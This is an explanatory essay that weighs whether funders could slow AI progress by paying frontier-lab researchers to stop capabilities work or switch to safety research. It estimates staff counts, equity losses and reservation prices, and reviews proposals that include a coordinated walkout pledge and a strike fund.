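# Paying AI capabilities researchers to leave: could it slow AI progress?

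## How AI research is staffed and what a buyout would change

In a buyout of AI researchers, an outside funder pays researchers to stop, for an agreed time, work that makes AI systems more capable. In a paid switch, the funder pays them to move from that work into making AI safe. In both cases the funder hopes for delay, meaning that a given level of AI capability arrives later than it would have without the programme. The length of any delay depends on how the leading companies do research and on what happens to the work when somebody leaves.

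### What the labs do

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the best in the world. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the best known. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and a few Chinese companies compete closely with them. The labs mostly sell access to their models. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token, a small chunk of text, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

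To make a model, one team typically collects and cleans huge amounts of text, code and images. Another team runs pretraining, in which the model learns to predict that material piece by piece, on many thousands of chips over weeks or months. In post-training, researchers then make the model more useful by training it on worked examples, human ratings and tasks that reward correct answers. Other staff write the software that keeps the chips in use, test the results, or run small experiments to find out which changes to include in the next big training run.

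Job titles give some idea of how AI companies divide their work. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's saved copy of the list of signatories to a July 2026 staff petition. The signatories from OpenAI include a pretraining systems lead, a tech lead for pretraining data, a post-training researcher and engineers working on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The list also includes a labour economist and, from Anthropic, a recruiter and a public sector salesman.

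Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to let AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Safety research is work whose main aim is to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the harm they can do. A single project can be both, because the first definition depends on the work's effect and the second on its aim.

Learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that helped the commercial race, and it would be hard to name one that helped more. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second predicts people would pick. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on this, because they wanted a way to teach a machine goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI then used the method to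 turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions.

Some researchers, like some projects, contribute to both capabilities and safety. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists arguments she has heard, including that capabilities work is good training for later safety work and that safety-minded people in capabilities jobs can push their employers towards safer choices. Whoever designs a buyout for capabilities researchers would have to decide how to treat people who contribute to both.

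### What goes into progress

Researchers are one input to AI progress. The others are compute (the computing power labs use to train models and run experiments on them), data, and the know-how a lab has built up from earlier models.

AI companies spend most of their money on compute. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic has signed long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. The company had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, so the commitments come to about $170 million per employee. Much of that computing will serve customers rather than research, but the commitments are still large compared with payroll.

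Data means the text and code that models learn from, as well as human ratings, practice tasks and, increasingly, the output of other models. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably included rival labs using Claude's answers to train their own models. A lab that does this gets some of the benefit of Anthropic's researchers without hiring them.

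Know-how is the hardest input to measure. It includes which promising ideas have already failed, how to rescue a failing training run, and what to work on next. Labs guard this knowledge, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers to keep competitors from benefiting. A lab can have plenty of staff and chips and still put them to work on the wrong things. After DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed several release dates, three engineers at the company blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize AI coding, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. If they are right, a management decision slowed one of the world's largest AI labs by months.

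Researchers' share of the work is changing too. Mint also reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the company's daily output of code per engineer averaged 45 times its 2024 level over the third quarter. Volume of code is a poor measure of research, since an engineer can add a lot of code without any good ideas. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the blogger thezvi, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", that is, using AI to build better AI. If that works, each remaining researcher might matter more, because they would direct many AI systems, or less, because those systems could continue the work without them.

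### How many people there are

Total headcounts are easy to find, but they vary by source. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces figures that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on 28 July 2026: 10,473 people at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google DeepMind and 5,567 at Anthropic.

These LinkedIn counts are probably too high. Anthropic's own figure of 5,300 dates from two months later, while the company was growing very fast; it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The gap is much wider at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* cites a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the company had 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. Either OpenAI exceeded that target by more than two thousand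 people five months early, or many of the LinkedIn profiles belong to contractors, former staff and people who use the word "employer" loosely.

Most of these people do not do capabilities research. The best available count for a buyout comes from Zeki Data, a British data company. Nolan (2026) reported its analysis in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Working from public information in August 2026, Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at 10 companies. It left out managers, executives, interns, customer-facing roles and non-technical staff, and it may have missed some people because it relied on public information.

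The 20,900 figure is also too broad for this purpose. It includes safety researchers and everybody with the title "member of technical staff", which OpenAI and Anthropic give out freely. An outsider cannot tell from that title who makes the models more capable. On the petition list that akrolsmir saved, it belongs to both Nicholas Joseph, who has led pretraining at Anthropic, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk.

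There seems to be no public count of the core group, the people whose absence would noticeably affect the next model. Nolan calls those with the experience to train and improve frontier models "a relatively small group" but gives no number. A defensible guess is a thousand if the group means people with rare skills in large training runs, or ten thousand if it means everyone whose daily work makes the models better. Buying out a hundred people would remove 10% of the group on the first guess and 1% on the second, and even those percentages assume that the hundred are typical.

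### Why anyone would pay, and what has to go right

People who want AI progress slowed mainly fear that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and some think this could lead to human extinction. Opponents answer that a slowdown would hold back the more careful companies and countries while reckless ones catch up, and would delay large benefits in areas such as medicine. Employees of the labs are part of this dispute too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, but not to slow it yet.

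Most ideas for slowing AI rely on governments or company policy. A smaller idea is to pay individual researchers to leave, which Grace mentions in passing as one way to get people to stop "even if they don’t agree with you". This would produce a useful delay only if all of the following hold, at least in part.

1. The researcher accepts. Everyone has a reservation price, the smallest payment at which they would take the offer, and for some people no realistic sum will reach it. Conviction may lower it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote, on signing the petition, that he used to wish big training wins were easier to find and now "kind of" wishes they were harder. Signing a petition costs much less than giving up a job, of course.

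2. The payment changes what the researcher does. Additionality is the share of paid-for departures that would not have happened without the payment. It could easily be low, since the people readiest to take the money may be those who are already halfway out of the door. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and several of the staff she interviewed described burnout.

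3. The researcher stays out of capabilities research for the agreed time, everywhere and not just at the old employer. By default they don't. Of the people who left DeepMind's research and advanced-engineering jobs in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, on the Zeki figures that Nolan reported. That is 60% to three competitors.

4. Others do not fully make up for the loss. The replacement rate is the share of a departed researcher's contribution that other people make up, whether they are new recruits or colleagues who take over the work. A rate of 100% means that the departure had no effect on research at all. Labs are certainly looking for people: Business Today's *OpenAI has over 800 job openings* has the number in its title.

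5. Less research labour means slower progress. The labour elasticity of progress is the percentage by which AI progress slows when research labour falls by one per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, losing 2% of the field's research labour would slow progress by 1%. If labs have more good ideas than chips to test them on, the elasticity could be close to zero.

6. The delay is worth having. Extra time helps if safety researchers, companies or governments do something with it that they would otherwise have done too late. It is worth much less if everyone carries on as before and reaches the same point a few weeks later.

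### One researcher

A funder might offer a pretraining engineer at a frontier lab two years of pay if she does no capabilities research in that time.

The researcher may refuse because her shares in the company are worth more than the offer. She may accept because she had already decided to leave in the spring and travel, so the funder pays for time off she would have taken anyway. Or she may accept and intend to keep the agreement, but eight months later a friend with a start-up calls to ask why his training run keeps crashing, and she ends up helping him most evenings.

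Suppose none of this happens, and Ilse leaves and stays away. She had planned to test twelve changes to the way the lab trains its models that quarter. Her manager gives the four most promising to a colleague, who drops his own weakest ideas to make room, so the lab loses only the team's least valuable experiments. The chips she would have used are running another experiment by that night. All of this happens before the lab has advertised her job. If the team was short of chips rather than ideas, her departure would make little difference to its results even if nobody picked up her work.

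Now suppose the researcher who left was unusually good, and her lab's next model comes out a week late. If a rival lab still releases an equally capable model on schedule, the funder has changed which company leads without delaying that level of capability. If the rival also slips by a week, there is a delay, and its value depends on whether anyone uses the extra week.

The chain can also help the funder. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that an unusually large number of people leaving DeepMind were setting up on their own and "bringing some of their friends with them". If Ilse's colleagues followed her out of the field instead of into a start-up, the lab would lose more people than the funder paid for, though her departure might not prompt anyone else to leave.

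Most of the steps would probably reduce the effect rather than eliminate it, but the reductions multiply. If half of the effect survives each of steps 2 to 5, a sixteenth is left. Step 1 is different because the funder pays almost nothing when a researcher declines the offer, but pays the full price for one who accepts and then fails at a later step.

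## Proposals to pay researchers to leave capabilities work

Nobody appears to have offered a real researcher a deal like Ilse's. As of October 2026 there is no public sign of a funder paying AI researchers to stop capabilities work, even as a small pilot. What exists is a collection of proposals, mostly posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people were arguing about the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, and its donors have funded a lot of AI safety research.)

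The proposals range in cost from nothing to a trillion dollars. A funder might pay researchers to stop working or to switch to safety research, or might fund efforts to change their minds, make leaving easier, or help them leave together. The distinction matters because a programme could change a thousand researchers' minds and still not delay AI progress at all.

### Paying people, or whole companies, to stop

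The simplest buyout proposal comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who asked in a few lines whether funders could pay existing capabilities researchers to sign a binding contract not to work on similar projects for a set time. The commenter also raised the idea of buying most of the projects that aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) and retiring them, at least in the West. The commenter tentatively guessed that this would cost $1 trillion, and hoped that other countries would follow, as they largely have on bioethics.

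These were questions rather than a plan, and the price now looks too low. IBTimes UK's headline about Anthropic's share sale puts that company alone at a potential $1.5 trillion. A buyer would also face the problem developers have when they assemble a building plot from many small owners. Each lab that closed would make the remaining ones more valuable, so the last few owners could demand almost any price.

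The comment combines buying a lab to shut it down with contracts that pay researchers to stop capabilities work. A funder who buys a lab gets its chips, models and trade secrets, but the researchers can easily find jobs elsewhere unless they have also signed contracts. Without those contracts, most of the money has gone to shareholders. Contracts alone would be far cheaper, because the funder pays only the people whose work it wants to stop. The commenter wondered whether new organisations would immediately fill the gap, which is a problem for both approaches.

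### A billion dollars to change minds

*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a 2022 LessWrong post, took up somebody else's suggestion to pay the world's thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A solution that alignment researchers could not "shoot down" would earn another $100 million. The person who suggested this was confident that everyone would take the million except about twenty people in industry who earned "silly amounts", though pay at the labs has risen a lot since then.

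The post's author expected the thousand researchers to fail and saw that as the proposal's appeal. After three months without progress, they would return to their old jobs and be more likely to agree, when a colleague asked, that alignment was a real and unsolved problem. Their three-month absence was a side effect, and any slowdown would come later, through what they said and chose to work on.

Failure might not persuade them. As the post acknowledged, a researcher who gets nowhere could decide that the organisers never specified the problem properly. He could also mistakenly believe that he has solved it. One commenter expected a thousand people to do this, without understanding what was supposed to be hard.

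Another reply to *Convincing All Capability Researchers* described a real case of this kind of deadlock. The computer scientist Stuart Russell co-wrote a paper on an AI that is unsure what people want, and so treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it should shut down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks he has refuted this as a solution, but Russell disagrees, according to the commenter. A programme with a thousand entrants could produce hundreds of such disputes. Some commenters wanted narrower problems, or judges who would say in advance what counted as progress, and either would probably help.

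Another commenter jokingly proposed the reverse offer of giving a hundred alignment researchers $1 million each to explain why AI will go wrong, with another $100 million for an argument that capabilities researchers can't refute. He didn't expect to win the prize, or to change his mind if he lost. I doubt many people on the other side would behave differently.

The calculation is different if the aim is delay. Having a thousand people away for three months removes 250 researcher-years of work, at $4 million per researcher-year. Commenters on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* predicted that employers would be furious at losing so many staff at once and might threaten to fire anyone who accepted. One proposed staggering the absences over two years, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time. That would be easier on the labs and better for the research, since each group could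 build on the last group's work. But it would cause less delay for the same 250 researcher-years, because a team can work around one missing colleague but may have to postpone a training run if it loses eight in the same quarter.

The payments proposed in *Convincing All Capability Researchers* might also have worked as an unintended buyout. One commenter pointed out that some people who receive a million dollars will retire or take a long break, and asked what would happen if 150 of them did. If each took a year off, that would add 150 researcher-years of absence to the planned 250, at no extra cost. A funder who mainly wanted delay might reasonably question whether the three months of alignment research were necessary.

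Other readers disliked the idea of rewarding people for having done something harmful. One, who claimed to have stayed out of AI for years for fear of bringing the apocalypse forward by a day, asked why that didn't earn a million too. Another compared the scheme to paying slaveowners to free their slaves, and called that a poor strategy for abolitionists. Somebody replied that Britain had done this, and had abolished slavery a generation before the United States and without a civil war. The reply is right about the history, but Parliament also made slavery illegal in most of the empire, so owners could not take the compensation and start again, whereas a private funder has no power to outlaw capabilities work.

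### Five million dollars for a switch

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) proposed paying people about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Candidates would be people like the mathematician Terence Tao, or anyone else whom a panel of leading safety researchers would put on their dream team. Contracts could be as short as three months, and pay could reach $1 billion for the right person. Fellows would be paid regardless of what they produced. They might start with a two-week retreat, spending one week reading and one talking to alignment researchers, and only those who were keen would then get the longer offer.

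Greg Colbourn worked on the document from November 2021 to November 2022. He was about to publish it when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and it seemed a bad time to talk about spending so much. By the time he published it in March 2023, Colbourn thought a global moratorium on AGI was more urgent.

Colbourn's plan was meant to speed up safety research. Most of the people on his list did not work on AI, so hiring them would have taken few researchers away from capabilities. Offering the same contract to the head of a pretraining team would mean paying a capabilities researcher to switch to safety, and some of its terms would carry over. Colbourn suggested keeping employers happy with a gift, for example $5 million for Tao's university alongside $10 million for Tao. A mathematics department might welcome that, but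 a lab with computing commitments of $170 million per employee would probably want much more in exchange for losing someone who knows how to use the computers.

Yudkowsky objected to this sort of hiring, in a passage Colbourn quoted at length, because people who became famous in fields where it is quickly clear who is right may do badly in a field where it isn't, and the funder will not be able to tell. Colbourn replied that this might be true but somebody should test it, and he was willing to put in a significant fraction of his own wealth. The objection matters much less to a funder who is paying to delay AI progress, because a capabilities researcher who spends a year writing useless alignment papers has still spent that year away from capabilities work.

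Colbourn's attempt to raise money is the closest any of these proposals has come to a test of whether funders would back it. He approached people and organisations who could have started the fellowship, and none took it on. When a reader asked whether the main AI safety funders had been interested, he replied that people there knew of the idea, but nobody was keen enough to try even the two-week retreat. He attributed this partly to a general aversion to downside risk. Funders sometimes turn down good ideas, but these had the money and motive to try the retreat, which was the cheaper version, and still didn't. A separate 2022 plan to recruit capabilities researchers into safety relied more on conversation and prestige, and it also drew heavy criticism.

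### Making it cheaper to go

A LessWrong writer guessed that at least a few capabilities researchers already wanted to leave, and suggested offering them personal help in moving on and a scholarship with very little paperwork. The writer did not specify an amount, and wanted to begin by finding such researchers and asking what was keeping them from leaving.

It is sensible to ask a researcher first what is keeping her in her job, because the answer helps show whether a scholarship would change what she does. If she says she can't afford her mortgage on a lower salary, a scholarship could make the difference. If she says she is leaving in June anyway, the funder doesn't need to pay her. However, she may realize that she is more likely to get the money if she gives the first answer.

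A related proposal followed the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees risked losing their shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that donors repay half of what whistleblowers lose, so somebody who gave up $2 million to speak freely would get $1 million back. The writer chose half because a person who has still lost $1 million is easier to believe. The writer also proposed an annual integrity prize of perhaps $100,000, awarded only after investigators had checked the winner's story.

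This money would pay whistleblowers for speaking out, and they could collect it and join a rival lab the following week. A buyout could still use the same formula, paying each researcher a fixed share of their documented loss. An offer based on salary alone will look too small to someone with a lot of unvested equity, whereas a share of the loss adjusts to each person, and the funder doesn't have to guess the least each would accept. The drawback is that the people with the most to lose, who may be the most valuable to the labs, would also be by far the most expensive.

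### Leaving together

*Do you work at an AI lab?* urges employees to quit but offers no money. Its author offered help finding another job and a short resignation email to copy. One reader answered that anyone who quit would probably be replaced by someone almost as good at the work and less concerned about the danger, so worried employees should stay until many of them could press for a pause together. The author then suggested a strike, and later a union. A sceptic thought strikers would lose their jobs, while the author thought the publicity would make it too awkward to fire expensive researchers. Either could be right, depending on how many people strike.

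*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, is an attempt to get the numbers first. Its author took some inspiration from biologists who had agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The AI version would go like this:

1. Organisers survey employees at the frontier labs to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what would stop them.
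2. Each signatory promises to walk away from capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab sign too. The proposal leaves both numbers open.
3. Signatories give their real names and prove where they work. A secure website keeps the names secret and publishes only a tally for each lab, with a letter in place of the lab's name.
4. When every lab has reached N, the pledge takes effect. The organisers publish the names and the signatories stop. They can take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or turn up and refuse to do anything except safety work.
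5. Until then, people can withdraw, and they should do so if they change employer.

The author could not run the scheme and offered it to anyone who could. Some practical problems remain unsolved, including how to verify a work email address without the employer finding out. The author also argued that the pledge would help even if it failed, because a lack of signatures would show that the industry cannot regulate itself. That may be right, but the argument calls for some caution because it treats every outcome as useful.

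### Why a threshold helps

Suppose Ilse still works at her lab, and three months away would cost her $300,000 in pay and shares. She thinks a pause matters, so she would accept that loss if several hundred others left with her, but not for the tiny effect of leaving alone. If she signs the pledge, one of three things happens.

If too few others sign, the pledge never takes effect, and she keeps her job and her $300,000. Signing does her no harm as long as her name stays secret. If the count is exactly one short, her signature sets off the whole walkout, and she would choose to give up her job for that. She doesn't leave alone in either case, which was what held her back. She is also safer leaving with the others, because a lab can easily dismiss one engineer but would hurt itself by dismissing a hundred.

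In the third case, enough people have signed without her. Her signature would then cost her $300,000 and add one more person to a walkout that would have happened anyway. She would do better to stay, especially as researchers who remain will suddenly be very valuable. The prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is a situation in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. A threshold works for people who would rather leave if enough others do, but it will not save the pledge if researchers see their own choice as a prisoner's dilemma.

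Some staff do call for a coordinated slowdown. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* petition, said that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But the petition, as quoted by Fortune (2026), is a request to the US government. Its 1,200 signatories did not commit to stop work, so their number is a poor guide to how many people would sign the pledge.

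The condition that every lab must reach N is also demanding. The pledge's author would count seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had a 70% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would reach it is about 8%. Without the two Chinese labs, it would be 17%. These figures are probably too low, since news that frightens people at one lab will frighten people at others, but one lab falling short would still stop the pledge from taking effect. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* gives sample tallies of 27, 98 and 125. If N were 100, the first two would fall short and nobody would leave.

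Labs left out of a walkout could catch up with the leaders. One reader estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. On that estimate, a walkout that excluded those labs could last only a few months.

### Adding a strike fund

The pledge as written includes no money, but its author lists lost income among the likely barriers to taking part and asks what support would help. Trade unions have long dealt with this problem by paying strikers part of their wages from a fund.

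An outside donor could do the same here by putting money into an account that pays out only if the pledge takes effect. The cost is the number of labs, times N, times the length of the walkout in years, times average annual pay, times the share of pay that the fund replaces. With seven labs, a hundred people at each, a three-month walkout, an illustrative average pay of $1 million and half of pay replaced, the fund would cost $87.5 million. That is $500,000 per researcher-year, against $4 million in *Convincing All Capability Researchers* and $5 million in Colbourn's plan. The fund is cheaper because the researchers bear half the loss themselves, and it would attract only those who believe in the cause.

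If the pledge never took effect, the donor would get the money back. With an 8% chance of taking effect, its expected cost would be about $7 million, but the full $87.5 million would have to be in the account for people to trust the offer. Paying signatories monthly, after checking that each is still away from capabilities work, would give them a reason not to return after a few weeks.

Three months' pay may be the smaller part of what researchers risk. If labs fired a tenth of the 700 and the fund covered a further year of their full pay, it would cost another $70 million. Some losses are hard to cover with money. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* notes that a foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Another employer willing to sponsor the visa would help her more than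 a payment would.

The donor could also offer a bonus in case the pledge fails. If too few people sign by the deadline, everyone who did sign would get a small payment, as economists have proposed for other joint projects. This would make signing worthwhile even for people who doubt the pledge will succeed. But it would be most worthwhile for people who are sure the pledge will fail and don't intend to leave, and their signatures would inflate the count that everyone else relies on.

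Compensating researchers also weakens the pledge's message. The pledge is meant to make governments take notice because researchers are giving up something that matters to them, and governments will be less impressed by 700 people on full pay. Repaying only half of what they lose, as the whistleblower proposal suggests, would work here too. But a donor who cares only about delay has no such reason to stop at half, and should pay whatever it takes to get the last few signatures at the most reluctant lab.

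## What it would cost and who would accept

How much it takes will differ from one researcher to the next, and salary is usually the small part. Suppose a funder wants someone to stay away from capabilities work for two years. She gives up her salary for that time (W). She also gives up her unvested equity (U), meaning shares that her employer has promised but hands over in instalments, so that anyone who leaves early loses the rest. She misses new share grants and any growth she was expecting (G). Her standing will slip (S), because two years is a long time in AI, and she will probably miss the work (J). But if she thinks the work is dangerous, she would also give up some money to stop doing it (D). Her reservation price is what remains:

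R = W + U + G + S + J − D

D can be negative. Many people at Anthropic believe the world is safer with them inside a leading lab, so they would want extra money to leave.

When working out what to pay a researcher for lost shares, it is easy to count growth twice, because the share price already reflects the growth the market expects. Anthropic's shares were priced at $83 and closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. A researcher who gets cash for her lost Anthropic shares can now buy the same shares, so the funder doesn't owe her anything extra for expected growth. She can't buy next year's grant, though. Someone who leaves OpenAI, which is still private, would also find it much harder to replace what she lost.

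### What the labs pay

OpenAI paid its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That figure excludes salary.

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated that this was $106,920 per employee per month, which is about $1.3 million a year. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the total, according to 凤凰网's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. Salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax made up the rest, roughly $450,000 per employee per year. These averages include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers.

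Base salaries vary a lot. US visa filings from early fiscal 2026, covering about 80 roles at Anthropic, list salaries of $112,778 to $500,000 for reinforcement learning researchers and $1.38 million for one "member of technical staff", according to Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore*.

The accounts understate what a researcher would lose by leaving, because companies generally record a share award at its value on the day they granted it. Anthropic's shares have risen enormously since it made most of its grants. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that when the company listed, employees held 1.03 billion stock units that had not vested, meaning they had not yet worked long enough to collect them. At $83 a share, those units were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. Employees also held options, which are rights to buy shares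 at an old, low price. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* puts the paper gains on these at $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The unvested $46 billion adds nearly $9 million per employee, so the average employee who resigned on the day of the listing would have given up about $25 million.

Few employees hold the average amount, however. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private shares, that about 600 of the 5,300 staff hold more than $100 million in equity and up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million. The median employee would then hold a little over $10 million. Most of that is probably unvested, because IBTimes UK reports that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, which means more than half the staff are recent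 arrivals. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity. Together, the two estimates suggest that a typical employee would forfeit something like $9 million by leaving. Both come from models that Reuters could not verify, so the figure could easily be off by a few million.

An Anthropic engineer with typical holdings and a $500,000 salary who left would lose $1 million in pay and $9 million in unvested shares over two years. Guesses for her other losses are $1 million in missed grants, $1 million in damage to her career and $500,000 for giving up a job she likes, which brings the total to $12.5 million. If she would pay $3 million to stop doing the work, her reservation price is $9.5 million. If she would pay $13 million, she would already have resigned, because that is more than she would lose by leaving.

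A few people cost far more. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). Andrew Tulloch joined Meta on a package that press reports valued at up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputed when it first appeared in 2025. Offers this large usually pay out over years and depend on targets or the share price, so the headline figure is closer to a maximum than a salary. Tulloch still decided to leave in less than a year, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*, and was rumoured to be either starting his own company or joining Anthropic. That may encourage a funder who can't match Meta, but in either case he would still be building AI.

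### Rich enough to leave

Companies about to go public sometimes worry that their staff will become rich enough to quit. Facebook warned in its 2012 prospectus that employees' new wealth could affect whether they kept working there. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* attributes a similar worry to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who reportedly fears that large sums will make it harder to keep people committed to the company's mission. It cites Anthropic's prospectus only for a more ordinary warning, that competition for qualified staff is exceptionally intense.

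Wealth affects the price of a buyout in two opposite ways. A million dollars doubles the savings of someone who has $1 million but adds only 2% to the savings of someone who has $50 million, so a richer researcher needs a larger payment to make up for losing work she loves. But she would also give up more money to get away from work that frightens her, since she can lose $9 million and still never have to worry about rent. A rising share price therefore raises the price of buying out enthusiastic researchers and may lower it for worried ones, possibly to zero.

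This will take a while to show, because most of the wealth is still on paper. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for fiscal 2026. Someone with $4 million in vested shares could sell $400,000 worth in November and another $1.4 million worth in the new year, before tax. Anyone who wants to quit but needs the cash, for example to buy a house, has a good reason to wait until then. A funder might sensibly wait too, to see who leaves without being paid to.

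Anthropic already tries to find out how much money matters to its recruits. Interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. This is close to asking for a reservation price, although candidates who want the job can guess which answer the company wants.

Some staff have turned down real offers because they care about more than pay. When Meta was recruiting in 2025, several Anthropic employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", Amodei said, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. He thought Meta was trying to buy their belief in the mission, "something that cannot be bought". If he is right, a safety funder would find these people just as hard to buy out, because they stayed for work they thought was worth doing and a buyout would require them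 to stop doing it.

### Who might say yes

The July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* letter offers the best public list of lab employees with doubts about the speed of progress. According to a count reproduced by thezvi, 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind had signed by the evening after its release. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, those are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of staff, or about 4% overall. The true shares are probably higher, since LinkedIn seems to overcount employees.

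The letter was a request to the government and did not commit its signatories to leave. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it without offering to resign. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying, "They don't want a pause". A funder would get very different answers from two of them. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures", while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

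Anthropic has by far the highest share of signatories, but its worried staff may also be the hardest to buy out, because employees there have huge unvested holdings and many are convinced that Anthropic is the responsible lab.

The letter had 1,224 signatories at launch. If half do capabilities research, and one in ten of those would take two years off if compensated for everything they lost, about 60 people would accept. Some people who didn't sign might also accept because they are worn out, bored, or worried but reluctant to sign petitions. If 1% of the other technical staff that Zeki counted would accept on the same terms, they would add about 200. So a funder with enough money could plausibly find a hundred people who would accept, but would struggle to find a thousand. These are guesses, though, and since nobody has asked the researchers, a survey could change them a lot in either direction.

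At least one researcher has left without being paid to. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared where AI was heading. He had been there four months, and staff must stay six before any of their stock vests, he told Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. If his grant was similar to a typical recent one, he would have earned a very large sum by staying two more months.

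Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he may have been able to afford the gesture better than most. Ynetnews reported that some people also suspected personal motives, but it gave no evidence for them. His case still shows that some researchers have a reservation price of zero or less, so a buyout would be wasted on them. If a funder had given Coxon $5 million in August, he would have left anyway, and the payment would have made his reasons for leaving less convincing.

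### The first people to apply

Any open offer has this problem. Leaving would cost the engineer in the earlier example $12.5 million. If all her colleagues face the same cost but differ in how much they would pay to stop doing capabilities work, those who would pay more than $12.5 million are leaving anyway. An offer of $5 million persuades those who would pay between $7.5 million and $12.5 million. The funder wants only the second group, but both will apply and the funder can't tell them apart.

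Suppose 200 researchers will leave the field over the next two years regardless, and an offer of $4 million persuades another 200 to leave. All 400 apply for 100 places. If the funder chooses at random, about 50 of those paid would otherwise have stayed, so additionality is 50% and each additional departure costs $8 million. Additionality would be lower if places were first come, first served, because people who have already decided to leave can apply immediately.

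The applicants will also tend to be the researchers who matter least to their labs. A flat payment appeals most to researchers with little unvested equity, a stalled project or an unresponsive manager. Governments that buy back fishing boats have the same problem when owners sell them their oldest boats. If the researchers behind the 50 real departures each contribute 60% as much as an average researcher, the funder has removed the equivalent of 30 average researchers from the field. At $400 million for the programme, that is about $13 million each.

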